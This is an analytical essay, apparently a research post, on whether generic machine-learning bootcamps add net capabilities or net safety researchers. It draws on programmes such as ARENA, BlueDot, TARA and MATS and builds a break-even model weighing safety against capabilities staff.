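The effect of lesson content on what graduates did next is easier to separate from other causes in one small course than in most. Barnard, Hardie and colleagues organised a nine-day ML camp in Cambridge in January 2023 with the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. It was for people with little or no ML experience who wanted to do technical safety research. Participants worked at their own pace through a curriculum based on the first two weeks of MLAB, with experienced mentors nearby.

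The Cambridge bootcamp's content was close to that of a generic ML bootcamp, but its purpose and participants were alignment-focused. Applying the second premise to the syllabus alone therefore gives the wrong answer. Even students who learned only ML there would have arrived motivated to work on alignment and met others with the same plans. They presumably also knew more about alignment than the average programmer.

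The announcement came out before the camp, so it doesn't report what participants did next. Finding that out would be more informative than another exit survey from ARENA. If most of the camp's participants went into safety work, lessons on alignment are probably unnecessary for people who already care about safety, and a generic course would serve them nearly as well. If many went into capabilities, then stating an interest in safety on an application form predicts little, and courses would need to select participants more carefully or help them more afterwards. Looking participants up on LinkedIn would take only an afternoon, though one small camp would give only a rough answer.

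Judging by the evidence from ARENA and BlueDot, safety lessons are probably the least important thing a generic course lacks. Most graduates who went into safety work already wanted to before their course began. Whether they manage it seems to depend on having contacts and a job to go to.

### Adding a safety module

The simplest remedy is to add some alignment teaching to a generic course, which costs little because free material already exists. ML4Good adapted parts of ARENA's curriculum, and organisers in several other countries have asked to use it too. The teaching may also be useful to students who stay in ordinary jobs, for example by leading them to test a model more carefully before they release it.

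A module is unlikely to send many of them into safety research. BlueDot's lower figure of 6% comes from people who had chosen a whole course on alignment, and a day of compulsory lectures for people who want a data job would surely do much less. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 students become seriously interested, that a fifth of those do the further study that safety employers expect, and that half of those find a job. The module has then added five people to the field:

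1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5.

These numbers are invented and probably optimistic. But the rates at each step multiply, so a module with no follow-up can easily achieve nothing. If nobody tells the 50 interested students what to read next or who to talk to, only one in 50 might continue instead of one in five, and the expected number of new safety workers falls to 0.5. Introducing the 50 to a local group or an alignment-focused course would probably do more good than doubling the length of the lectures.

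This also suggests a cheaper design, in which every student gets a short introduction to alignment and only those who ask for the full course take it. BlueDot's 2022 course cost £440 per student. At that price, the full course would cost £440,000 for all 1,000 students, but £22,000 for the 50 who ask for it, plus a little for the introduction.

A module could also backfire. Someone who learns that advanced AI may transform the world might apply to a frontier company and find more capabilities jobs than safety jobs there. The risk seems small for graduates of general bootcamps, because few would get either kind of job, but it is a reason for the module to cover what different employers do.

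### Requiring an alignment course first

A commenter on Kidd's 2022 list suggested requiring an introductory safety course. This would work partly by teaching people and partly by discouraging those who aren't interested enough to finish. The requirement suits programmes that safety funders pay for. ARENA had roughly ten applicants for every place in 2024 and 2025, so it could lose the less committed ones and still fill its places.

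The requirement is useful only if it is checked well. A certificate from BlueDot's 2022 course would have proved little, because staff could not be sure who had attended. BlueDot now records attendance and participants tick off each reading, which is better evidence of effort, but someone who wanted free ML training could still sit through the sessions. A conversation about the applicant's plans would be harder to fake than course completion, and requiring both would be harder still to get around.

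The reading requirement makes little sense for a commercial provider or a ministry. Most of their applicants want a job in technology and would go to a competitor that didn't ask for weeks of reading on an unrelated subject, so the number of trained engineers would hardly change. A provider that kept the requirement would end up with a small alignment-focused course, which may be worth running but does not make generic courses any safer.

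### Help with finding safety jobs

The shortage of jobs stopped even committed people, so help after the course may matter more than changes to its content. In 2025 ARENA made its final week a career week as well as a project week. Participants heard from staff at Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute and could talk one-to-one with earlier graduates who now worked in safety. Oliveira described much less follow-up at ML4Good, mainly occasional conference meetups and updates. She said people with industry experience were easier to place than those with purely academic backgrounds, which is encouraging for a generic course whose students are changing careers.

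This kind of help is expensive if it requires bringing people together for weeks. According to a reader who looked it up, the grant for ARENA's 2024 round was £245,895, or about £7,450 per participant. An ML4Good camp costs about €30,000, or €1,500 per participant. Introductions by email and a list of vacancies would cost a generic provider very little, but they would achieve less.

Coaching one of several hundred applicants mostly changes who gets the job, so displacement limits what job help can do, as it does on the capabilities side. Grants for independent research and funding for new organisations avoid this by creating new positions. The ARENA participant who was running out of money was trained and willing to work on safety. A few months' pay might have kept them out of capabilities work, at about the cost of putting one more person through the course.

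## Whether people with general ML training later move into safety work

A generic bootcamp could still help safety if enough of its graduates later moved into safety work. The argument's fifth premise is that too few do. Nobody seems to have followed a generic bootcamp's graduates long enough to check, so the evidence comes from safety employers, surveys of people already in the field and individual careers.

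### Why later moves could matter

Safety teams need people who can train models and run experiments on them, regardless of why they first learned to. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, an interview from his time at DeepMind, Leike said the company's technical safety team would love to hire more people with an ML doctorate or equivalent experience and "just get them to work on AI safety".

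Those skills take years to learn. In 2015, Marius Hobbhahn got the book that interested him in AI risk. According to Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*, he then completed two bachelor's degrees by 2018 and a master's in ML by 2020, and worked on a doctorate until 2023. He began safety research on the side in 2022 and founded Apollo Research after taking part in MATS in early 2023, more than seven years after he got the book. Someone who already knew ML when they became worried could have started much sooner.

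Engineers can also become worried about AI risk later, as they watch the models improve. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* describes a "Plea to the Laid-off" that a former Google employee published in May 2026, which brought 27 calls in 24 hours. This is a small sign of interest, since the callers may already have cared about AI risk and may not have been ML engineers.

Later moves into safety work could become more valuable if funding grows. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects much more funding for safety soon, partly from Anthropic donors and partly because the public will become more alarmed. Good people to fund would then be scarce. If so, the field could grow faster by recruiting from a large pool of trained engineers than by teaching ML to each new recruit.

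### Three routes into safety

People with ML skills reach safety work by at least three routes. Some choose safety first and learn ML to do it. Others work in ML and later move into safety. A third group uses ML skills in government, to test AI systems or help write policy.

Hobbhahn chose safety before he trained in ML and would have looked for that training anyway, so his career doesn't suggest that ordinary ML students end up in safety. Only the careers of people who move into safety after their training, or who take their skills into government, are evidence that general ML training supplies safety staff.

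*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* tells the stories of nine people, including Hobbhahn, none of whom had a career in ML before becoming interested in AI risk or effective altruism. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, came across both communities at 14. He still expected to go into finance, and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street before spending a year on safety internships. But the author chose only people who had started within the past five years, and describes the selection as cherry-picked. People who started earlier, or whom the author doesn't know, may have followed other routes.

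Catherine Olsson is closer to an example of someone who moved into safety work later. She began a doctorate on computational models of human vision, eventually decided to work directly on AI safety, and then worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and Anthropic. Daniel Ziegler left an ML doctorate at Stanford, spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI, and got the job. It isn't clear when either of them first became worried about AI, but Ziegler's case shows how quickly someone who already has ML skills can move into safety work.

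The best evidence of later moves into safety work comes from inside the frontier companies. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that these companies separate safety research from implementation, the work of adding a safety measure to a product without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The companies fill implementation jobs largely with their existing engineers, who already know the systems.

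Those engineers need not have worried about AI risk beforehand, so this route doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind. But it requires senior engineering skill, usually from years in industry, and a job at a frontier company, which few graduates of general bootcamps get. The company may also hire someone else to do the engineer's old job, in which case safety gains a worker but capabilities work doesn't shrink.

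### What safety employers lack

Safety employers don't seem to find general ML skill the hardest thing to hire for. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), a survey of 38 people running organisations in the field, reports that the hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* most wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. For engineers, that included the technical depth to make good design decisions on complex systems.

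The shortage Leike described is therefore now more specific. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, finds plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. According to MATS Research, this makes employers extremely selective, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls.

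The people MATS Research interviewed thought the kind of training ML bootcamps offer was important. They also wanted candidates who could find their way around a large codebase and coordinate with other teams, skills people mostly learn at work. A few weeks of training is therefore a useful start, but a bootcamp graduate probably needs several years in industry before a safety team would struggle to find someone equally good.

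Such a person may be able to learn about safety quickly. Several people in the 80,000 Hours survey said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give enough background to someone with one to three years of relevant experience, though not for technical research jobs. This supports the case for training people in general ML first, but it doesn't show how many experienced engineers want to take such a course or fellowship.

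Nobody seems to have published figures on what safety staff did before they joined the field. Clay's study of LinkedIn profiles followed fellows into their later jobs. The same profiles could also show how many had worked in ML before their first safety course or job.

### Using ML skill in government

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites unpublished data showing high demand for people with both technical and policy knowledge, but warns that public information on these jobs is scarce and often old.

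Graduates of a generic ML course have technical skills but lack the knowledge of government that policy work also requires. MATS Research reports that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how policy gets made, and that people learn this mainly through mentoring and government internships. Some posts also require citizenship, a security clearance, or a degree in law or policy.

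An official who takes an ML course already has policy experience, and people in the 80,000 Hours survey thought that one to three years of it was plenty for someone entering AI policy. A generic course might therefore help a civil servant who has to assess AI systems more than it helps another programmer. The civil servant doesn't need to be worried about catastrophe to work on safety, because the job already involves checking whether systems are safe. But few people on generic courses are civil servants, and there are no figures on how many later join a government testing team.

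### What Coefficient Giving's survey can show

In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of 329 people, 25% of respondents named a university group among their four main career influences, and 2% named MLAB or REMIX. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* also reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving was funding.

No ML degree, ordinary technology job or general bootcamp appears in the published list, but this is limited evidence against generic training because of how the survey was run. Coefficient Giving found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that recruit for the field, so an engineer who had moved from industry without joining these networks was less likely to receive the survey. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have made them think of programmes that Coefficient Giving funded.

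The list is also incomplete. It omits some answers that people gave, such as "my partner" and "inherent curiosity", either because too few people gave them or because the author left out that kind of answer when sorting. An ML degree could be missing for either reason.

A larger problem is that people don't usually describe a skill as an influence. When the author separately asked Hobbhahn what had mattered most, he named people, funding and MATS. He didn't mention his master's degree or doctorate in ML, although he did both to prepare for safety work. The survey's question could likewise miss general ML training for everyone who had it.

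So the survey, which mostly captures influences from 2020 to 2022, can't show that general ML training played no part. It would have helped to also ask respondents where they learned their technical skills and what job they had when they first took AI risk seriously.

### How many people change each year

There is no published estimate of how many ML workers move into safety each year, but the size of the field limits the number. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that there were about 600 technical safety staff in 2025, 21% more than the year before, which is an increase of about 100. If another 50 people joined to replace those who left, and half of all who joined had worked in ML, about 75 ML workers would have moved into safety that year.

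Seventy-five people a year is about one in 7,000 of the 519,000 AI developers whom Rathinam and Kinoshita count in the United States. The true rate for ML workers is lower, since people join the safety field from all over the world. At one in 7,000 a year, about 0.4% of ML workers would move into safety over a 30-year career. The 8,200 ML engineers and data scientists certified under India's PMKVY scheme would supply roughly one safety worker a year.

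The number of leavers and the share with ML careers are guesses. The count of safety staff may miss engineers who move to safety implementation inside frontier companies, so the true number could be several times higher. The rate also varies greatly between employers. If all 75 people who move each year came from the roughly 10,600 non-safety staff at the four leading companies, 0.7% of them would move each year, about 50 times the rate for AI developers in general.

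### TARA

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is one way for people with jobs to move into safety work. Its first round ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, with a full day of teaching every Saturday for 14 weeks. Participants used ARENA's exercises and studied for an average of nearly three and a half additional hours a week. The organisers left out reinforcement learning because the full ARENA course would have taken 25 weeks at this pace.

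According to TARA's report on the round, 46 people applied and the organisers admitted 21 without interviews. They included software engineers, students and ML researchers at universities. Each paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, and the 19 who finished got back 165. On average they put their chances of completing the ARENA material alone at 42%, so the fixed Saturday schedule and the company of other participants probably helped.

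At the end of the course, 15 of the 19 were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety, and one was less motivated, mainly because the course was hard. A later announcement by TARA gives the share who were more motivated as 89%, which would be 17 of the 19, and adds that 45% of participants were full-time professionals. Six months later, 29% had won places on further competitive fellowships and 29% had moved into safety roles.

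TARA (2026) reports that after a year, 9 of the 15 graduates the organisers had tracked had found a fellowship or a safety role. If the four untracked graduates had found neither, the share would fall from 60% to 47%. The published figure doesn't separate fellowships from jobs. Still, the round cost only 18,880 Australian dollars, or about 2,100 for each of the nine. Volunteers did much of the organising and the venues were free, so a round that paid for both would cost more.

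TARA shows that people can prepare for safety work without giving up a job or leaving their families for months. It doesn't show that ML engineers in general want to, because the program looks for applicants who are already passionate about reducing catastrophic risk. TARA also had no comparison group, so some of the nine might have found the same places without it.

TARA is considering Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad, among other cities, for its second round of 2026, depending on who applies. An engineer in one of those cities could then retrain without emigrating, though there would still be few local safety jobs.

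### Taking a capabilities job to gain skill

Some people who already want to reduce AI risk plan to learn in a capabilities job and move to safety work later. 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether those worried about AI should take such jobs, and published the 11 replies in *Anonymous advice*. One reply refers to GPT-4 as still to come, so the replies probably date from before March 2023.

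The experts disagree partly about how much harm one junior employee does. Expert 1 thinks that, on a wide range of views, the good from what an early-career person learns at a leading company probably outweighs the harm from their contribution to capabilities. Expert 8 estimates that one more person adds about 1/6,000 to the field, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, in 2021. Expert 8 thinks the benefits to safety are much larger, because that person can learn from other areas of ML and perhaps influence an AI company from within.

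Expert 3 replies that some alignment problems take a long time to solve, however many people work on them. For example, a problem might take 20 years to solve before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) exists, but ten years with an AGI to study. If there are only five years between the first AGI and disaster, researchers can solve half the problem in that time. Assuming steady progress, the other half takes ten years of work before AGI, and speeding up capabilities shortens the time available for that work. Expert 9 adds that a few top researchers and engineers account for much of the progress, so it matters a great deal whether a very talented person works on capabilities or safety.

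The experts disagree less about the jobs that most graduates of general bootcamps get. Expert 5, who sees no existing plan for avoiding disaster, suggests working for a company that doesn't extend frontier capabilities or publish its advances. Expert 6 thinks that applying ML to a real-world problem deserves less scrutiny than making large models more efficient to train, and tells students not to worry much about their projects. An ordinary data job at a bank would probably satisfy both. But it teaches less of what a frontier safety team needs, so the least harmful jobs may prepare people more slowly for safety work.

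### Drift

People who plan to move into safety work later may stop wanting to. Expert 1 has seen staff at capabilities companies hold or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspects this is largely because of wishful thinking and pressure to conform. Expert 4 would not be surprised to hear of someone who joined OpenAI or DeepMind to build skills, made friends there, came to admire the systems, and ended up thinking the risk was overblown without hearing any argument that would have convinced them when they joined.

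Expert 4 would favour taking a capabilities job to gain skill if the person keeps friends who worry about AI risk and keeps reading about it, but would otherwise oppose it. Expert 10 advises people to avoid a financial position that makes it hard to switch. An engineer with a large mortgage may find it difficult to accept a charity's salary even if their views haven't changed.

These are impressions, and nobody seems to have measured how often drift happens. People who think alignment is easy may be more likely to take capabilities jobs. Some people may also change their minds for good reasons, after learning more about how the systems work.

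A typical graduate of a generic bootcamp has no plan to move into safety work, so they can't drift away from one. But the same social pressure could keep them from becoming worried about AI risk. They are also less likely than 80,000 Hours readers to have friends who would raise the subject.

### Delay

If AI advances quickly, people who move into safety work later are less useful to it. Suppose each year there is a chance *h* that AI passes the point after which a new safety worker can't help. Someone who moves after *t* years then has a (1 − *h*)^*t* chance of arriving in time.

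| Years before moving | 5% chance a year | 10% chance a year | 20% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |

At 20% a year, an engineer who waits five years has to be about three times as useful as an equally committed person who starts now. At 5%, the engineer has to be only 30% more useful. Five years of experience could easily make someone 30% more useful, and for some jobs it may make them three times as useful.

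AI agents may be increasing the value of experience. The people MATS Research interviewed said senior engineers were far better at using AI tools because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. A recent bootcamp graduate may therefore find little to do by moving straight into safety, but may be too late to help if they wait.

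One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guesses that half the people who begin studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Another replies that most of the field's impact doesn't come from research. A third says they have often seen people do useful work within a year of getting involved.

People who already have ML skills should be among the quickest to become useful in safety work. But most graduates of general bootcamps would first have to become interested in safety, which could take many years or never happen, and more ML training doesn't make that happen sooner.

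## How many safety researchers would make up for the added capabilities work

A generic ML bootcamp adds some capabilities researchers soon after it ends, and perhaps a few safety researchers years later. Whether it does net harm depends on how much capabilities work one safety researcher makes up for. Let *s* be the number of safety researchers a course adds, *c* the number of capabilities researchers it adds, and *w* the number of capabilities researchers that one safety researcher offsets. The course is net positive when

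s × w > c.

Both *s* and *c* are counterfactual and allow for displacement. The net-neutral ratio, at which benefit and harm cancel out, is one safety researcher to *w* capabilities researchers. The rule assumes that faster capabilities progress is bad, so someone who welcomes it would see no harm to offset.

### The values people have proposed

In 2023 Kidd estimated that one more median MATS participant working on safety would make up for 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, which puts *w* at 5 to 10. He thought that most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation", which brings dangerous systems no closer, and that one more person can achieve more in safety because it has more easy problems that nobody has tackled yet. He used the figure to defend MATS, arguing that even if each round produced one to five capabilities researchers, which he thought very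 unlikely, a single safety researcher would roughly make up for them.

A 2026 comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, probably also by Kidd, puts the net-neutral ratio closer to 1:100 but says 1:10 would not be crazy. The comment doesn't explain the change. Growth in the AI industry could account for some of it, because each new capabilities researcher is now a smaller part of a larger workforce. At the growth rates given earlier, frontier companies' staff grew four- to ninefold between 2023 and 2025, while the safety field roughly doubled. Capabilities staff per safety worker therefore rose perhaps two- to fivefold, which is less than the ten- to twentyfold rise in *w*.

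Both values are judgements, because measuring *w* would require knowing how much each kind of researcher changes the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Both also probably come from the same person, who runs a training programme that looks better the higher *w* is.

Kidd's first reason implies that *w* should depend on who counts as a capabilities researcher. If *c* includes everyone who builds AI products, *w* should be high, because most of them do little for frontier models. If *c* includes only frontier researchers, that reason no longer applies and *w* should be lower. Using the high *w* with the narrower *c* would make a course look better than it is.

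### What the rule implies for 1,000 graduates

The table shows how many safety researchers a course would have to add per 1,000 graduates to break even. The values of *c* come from the invented example in the earlier four-factor estimate.

| Capabilities researchers added (*c*) | Basis | Needed if *w* = 5 | Needed if *w* = 10 | Needed if *w* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | The example after automation has halved two of its factors | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
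| 10 | The original example | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | Every factor at the top of its range | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 200 | Everyone who takes a capabilities job | 40 | 20 | 2 |

The last row isn't adjusted for displacement or for beginners' lower productivity, so the number of safety researchers has to be a simple headcount too. Comparing 200 people in capabilities jobs with a reduced count of safety researchers would exaggerate the harm.

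A generic course probably adds very few safety researchers. On the earlier rough estimate, about one AI developer in 7,000 moves into safety each year. If 200 of the 1,000 graduates become AI developers and work for 30 years, slightly fewer than one will move into safety. If, as on the capabilities side, only a quarter of this work would not have happened without the course, then *s* is about 0.2. With *c* at 10, the course breaks even when *w* is a little under 50, so it does net harm at Kidd's first value and net good at the second.

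Allowing for delay makes the result worse. If there is a 5% chance each year that AI passes the point where new safety workers can help, only about half of these moves come in time, and *w* has to be more than 90. But the rate of moves used here could be several times too low, and *c* could be far lower or higher than 10. These numbers are too uncertain to determine whether a typical generic course does net harm.

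A small change could determine whether the safety work makes up for the added capabilities work. The safety module in the earlier example led five graduates in 1,000 into safety jobs. Even if only a quarter of their work was extra, the module would add 1.25 safety researchers, enough to offset ten capabilities researchers when *w* is 10. Without any follow-up, the module led to only 0.5 safety jobs per 1,000 graduates, or 0.125 extra researchers after the same reduction, which would offset ten capabilities researchers only if *w* were about 80.

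MATS passes the test easily. According to the 2026 comment, it has eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in a capabilities job, so it is net positive if *w* is above one eighth. These figures count jobs rather than counterfactual effects, so a sceptic could suppose that seven or more of the eight would have worked in safety anyway. If MATS made the difference for only one in ten of the alumni in safety jobs (0.8 of every eight), and was fully responsible for the one capabilities job, *w* would have to be above 1.25 for the programme to be net positive. Both of Kidd's values are well above that.

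A programme's total benefit depends on its size as well as its ratio of safety to capabilities researchers. When *w* is 10, a programme that adds ten safety researchers and one capabilities researcher does as much good as adding 9.9 safety researchers and no capabilities researchers. A stricter programme that adds one safety researcher and no capabilities researchers has a better ratio but does about a tenth as much good. Strict selection is therefore worthwhile only if it turns away few people who would have done safety work.

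### The ratio between the two fields

Some people instead judge training by the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. Another commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS sent 500 people into each field, the totals would be 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter thought this would be a big improvement, even on the very pessimistic assumption that half of participants went into capabilities.

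The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers improves only if more than one in 11 newcomers enter safety. If only ten of 1,000 newcomers did, the ratio would rise from 10:1 to about 10.9:1. Fewer than 1% of a generic course's graduates probably enter safety work, so if many graduates become capabilities researchers, generic courses almost certainly do harm on this measure.

The answer depends heavily on the starting ratio. Four leading companies have about 10,600 staff outside safety, and there are 1,100 safety workers worldwide. That gives a ratio of about 9.6:1, which happens to be almost the same as in the invented example. Counting only those companies' own safety staff gives 28:1, and one newcomer in 29 would then have to enter safety.

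This measure is the break-even rule with *w* set equal to the present ratio. If there are *C* people in capabilities work and *S* in safety work, the ratio improves when

s × (C / S) > c.

So anyone who uses the measure assumes that a 1% larger safety field exactly makes up for a 1% larger capabilities field. A simple argument supports this if what matters is how much safety work people finish before dangerous AI arrives. If 1% more capabilities staff shortens the remaining time by 1%, then 1% more safety staff would make up for the lost time.

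But capabilities progress also depends on compute. On the earlier cost estimate, 1% more capabilities staff speeds up progress by only about a third of a percent. That would make *w* three times the ratio between the fields, which is 30 if the ratio is 10:1 and 84 if it is 28:1. But safety researchers also need compute, so adding more of them also has a less than proportional effect, and the multiplier is probably below three.

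This gives a rough range for *w* of 10 to 84, so neither 10 nor 100 looks absurd. A value of 5 looks low for today's fields, unless adding people does little to speed up safety research.

### Safety problems that more people can't speed up

Some alignment problems may have to be solved one after another because each depends on the last. If so, adding safety researchers speeds up the work much less than the simple argument implies, while faster capabilities progress still reduces the time available.

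Kidd, in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, tried to work out how large the safety field should be. He assumed that aligning highly capable AI would be as hard as the Apollo programme, which he put at 90,000 engineers and scientists working for nine years, or 810,000 person-years. He also assumed that AI systems would make each safety researcher 30 times as productive, and that there would be about three years to do the work. On those assumptions, the field needs

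810,000 / (30 × 3) = 9,000 researchers,

about eight times as many people as it had in 2025. If that is right, an extra safety researcher is valuable because the field is far too small.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research liked the spirit of the calculation but thought it too "wacky" to be informative, partly because he believed it combined inconsistent forecasts. Another reader pointed out that it had no term for research that people must do in sequence. Without that term, it will always show that the field needs many more people.

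If safety progress were limited only by a sequence of steps that extra people can't shorten, *w* would be close to zero and even a programme like MATS might do net harm. This seems unlikely, since better researchers may find shorter routes and policy staff can help by gaining more time. But the argument weakens the case for adding many ordinary researchers, and most safety researchers who started on a generic course would probably be ordinary.

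### A few people with very large effects

Kidd's values are for median researchers, but a few exceptional people may do most of the important work. Suppose that one bootcamp graduate in 10,000 achieves as much as 1,000 median capabilities researchers, and would not have entered the field otherwise. On average, that adds the equivalent of 100 median researchers for every 1,000 graduates, ten times the original estimate of *c*. About nine in ten groups of 1,000 graduates would include no such person, so a provider could track its graduates carefully and still miss most of its effect.

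Safety programmes also produce exceptional people. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, around 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, or roughly 45 people if the figure covers all 446 participants. Some founders have created jobs for other safety researchers, as Hobbhahn did at Apollo Research. Others may sell tools that mainly make AI products more reliable and easier to market, so not every founder adds to *s*.

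Exceptional people therefore make it harder to be sure about any programme's effect, but they count more heavily against generic courses. An exceptional graduate of a generic course will probably work in capabilities, because nearly all its graduates with AI jobs do. As with founders, though, that person might have done the same work without the course.

### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

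The basic rule treats safety researchers as if they never contributed to capabilities. If each one also does as much for capabilities as *e* capabilities researchers, the rule becomes

s × (w − e) > c.

A small side effect barely changes the number of safety researchers needed. If *w* and *c* are both 10, raising *e* from 0 to 1 increases that number from 1 to about 1.1. But if *e* is larger than *w*, adding any number of safety researchers does net harm.

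Training from human feedback is the most disputed example. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, as saying that safety research should usually account for only a small part of capabilities progress. He argued that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would increasingly have adopted human feedback anyway.

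*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the idea that work does little harm if others would soon have done it. It argues that markets become efficient only through heavy competition and effort by well-informed people, so a useful idea can go unused for some time. The question of displacement therefore applies to ideas as well as jobs. Christiano's argument is probably stronger now than when few companies built language models, because many more people are looking for ways to improve them.

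A more radical objection is that much alignment research works only on today's models and will fail once systems become far more capable. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* suggested that people doing such research could be counted as capabilities researchers, though the commenter no longer believed the most extreme version of this view. Some alumni may already count as both. Kidd noted that in the 2024 survey, MATS alumni on safety teams at frontier companies generally described their work as alignment, but some also ticked capabilities.

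MATS can still be net positive even if many of its safety alumni really work on capabilities. If four of every eight do, the ratio of safety to capabilities alumni becomes 4:5, and MATS is net positive when *w* is above 1.25. If seven of every eight do, the ratio becomes 1:8 and *w* has to be above 8, so MATS would be net negative at Kidd's lowest value of 5 but net positive at 10 or 100.

### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

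Another comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that efforts to get people working on extinction risk led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter thought such efforts have probably done far more harm than good so far if those companies count, though it is not clear that they should.

The history gives this argument some support. Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic* summarises a New York Times account in which many of the companies' backers feared advanced AI and wanted the power to shape it. Of the three companies, Anthropic has the history closest to a talent pipeline. In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and started Anthropic, which they said would put safety first. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical account,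 says that prominent people in the safety community encouraged engineers to apply and that allied billionaires invested. It criticises Anthropic for then shifting towards commercial models for customers such as Amazon and the military.

One commenter, probably Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts the harms this broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. The same movement built a long public record of taking AI risk seriously for altruistic reasons, and is one of the few groups people turn to for advice on what to do about AI. The commenter thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, but also found it quite plausible that the overall effect had been negative. Another commenter doubted that slower progress would have given people much useful time, and thought that a world without the movement would be facing the same risks with less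 awareness of them.

The break-even rule is of limited use here. Suppose the movement has added 5,000 median capabilities researchers. Making up for them would take 500 safety researchers (nearly half of the 2025 field) at *w* = 10, or 50 at *w* = 100. But *w* describes one more person joining a field of roughly its present size. Counting researchers also leaves out that a new frontier company attracts investors and pushes its rivals to move faster.

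This argument counts less against generic courses than against safety programmes. The founders and backers acted because they believed that AI would transform the world and that careful people should build it. A course that never discusses catastrophic risk is unlikely to persuade anyone of that.

### Today's commercial investment

The commenter who defended the movement also expected future speedups from safety training to be much smaller than past ones, because so much money and interest now come from people unconcerned about catastrophic risk. Adding an engineer to today's industry speeds it up far less than helping to found one of its first companies did.

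This is a good reason to think *w* has risen, and it applies to generic courses too. Those courses could still be harmful, because they also add very few safety researchers. If a course adds nobody to safety work, even a tiny amount of extra capabilities work makes it net negative under the rule, though the harm would be too small to justify much effort to prevent it.

### Judging programmes by the incentives of the jobs they lead to

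Because *w* is so uncertain, some people prefer a test that doesn't need it. One commenter, probably Habryka, proposes asking whether a programme mainly sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, rather than to jobs where the main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, with some pressure to be accurate. The commenter was fairly confident about predicting which kinds of programme would turn out well, but said that this short version didn't capture the whole judgement.

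The test has an advantage over counting job titles, because incentives affect what people do years later. Someone who joins a safety team at a frontier company may be pressed to work on whatever improves the next product. A government tester faces less of that pressure, even if both start with the same views and skills.

The test works less well for general courses because it doesn't measure the size of the effect. A company that sells AI products and a team training the next large model both reward people for making AI more useful, but an engineer on the training team can do far more to advance frontier capabilities. Many graduates also take jobs that the test hardly covers, such as building a fraud detector for a bank, where the incentives have little to do with either powerful AI or public understanding.

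The test could also cover harms that the break-even rule leaves out. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists misrepresenting the main ideas to a wide audience, alienating people who might have been sympathetic, and giving influence to people who make the field worse. It describes these harms as real but probably much smaller than the benefits, and recommends judging each programme by its effect on the people it reaches. For a generic course, that would mean finding out which employers hire its graduates.
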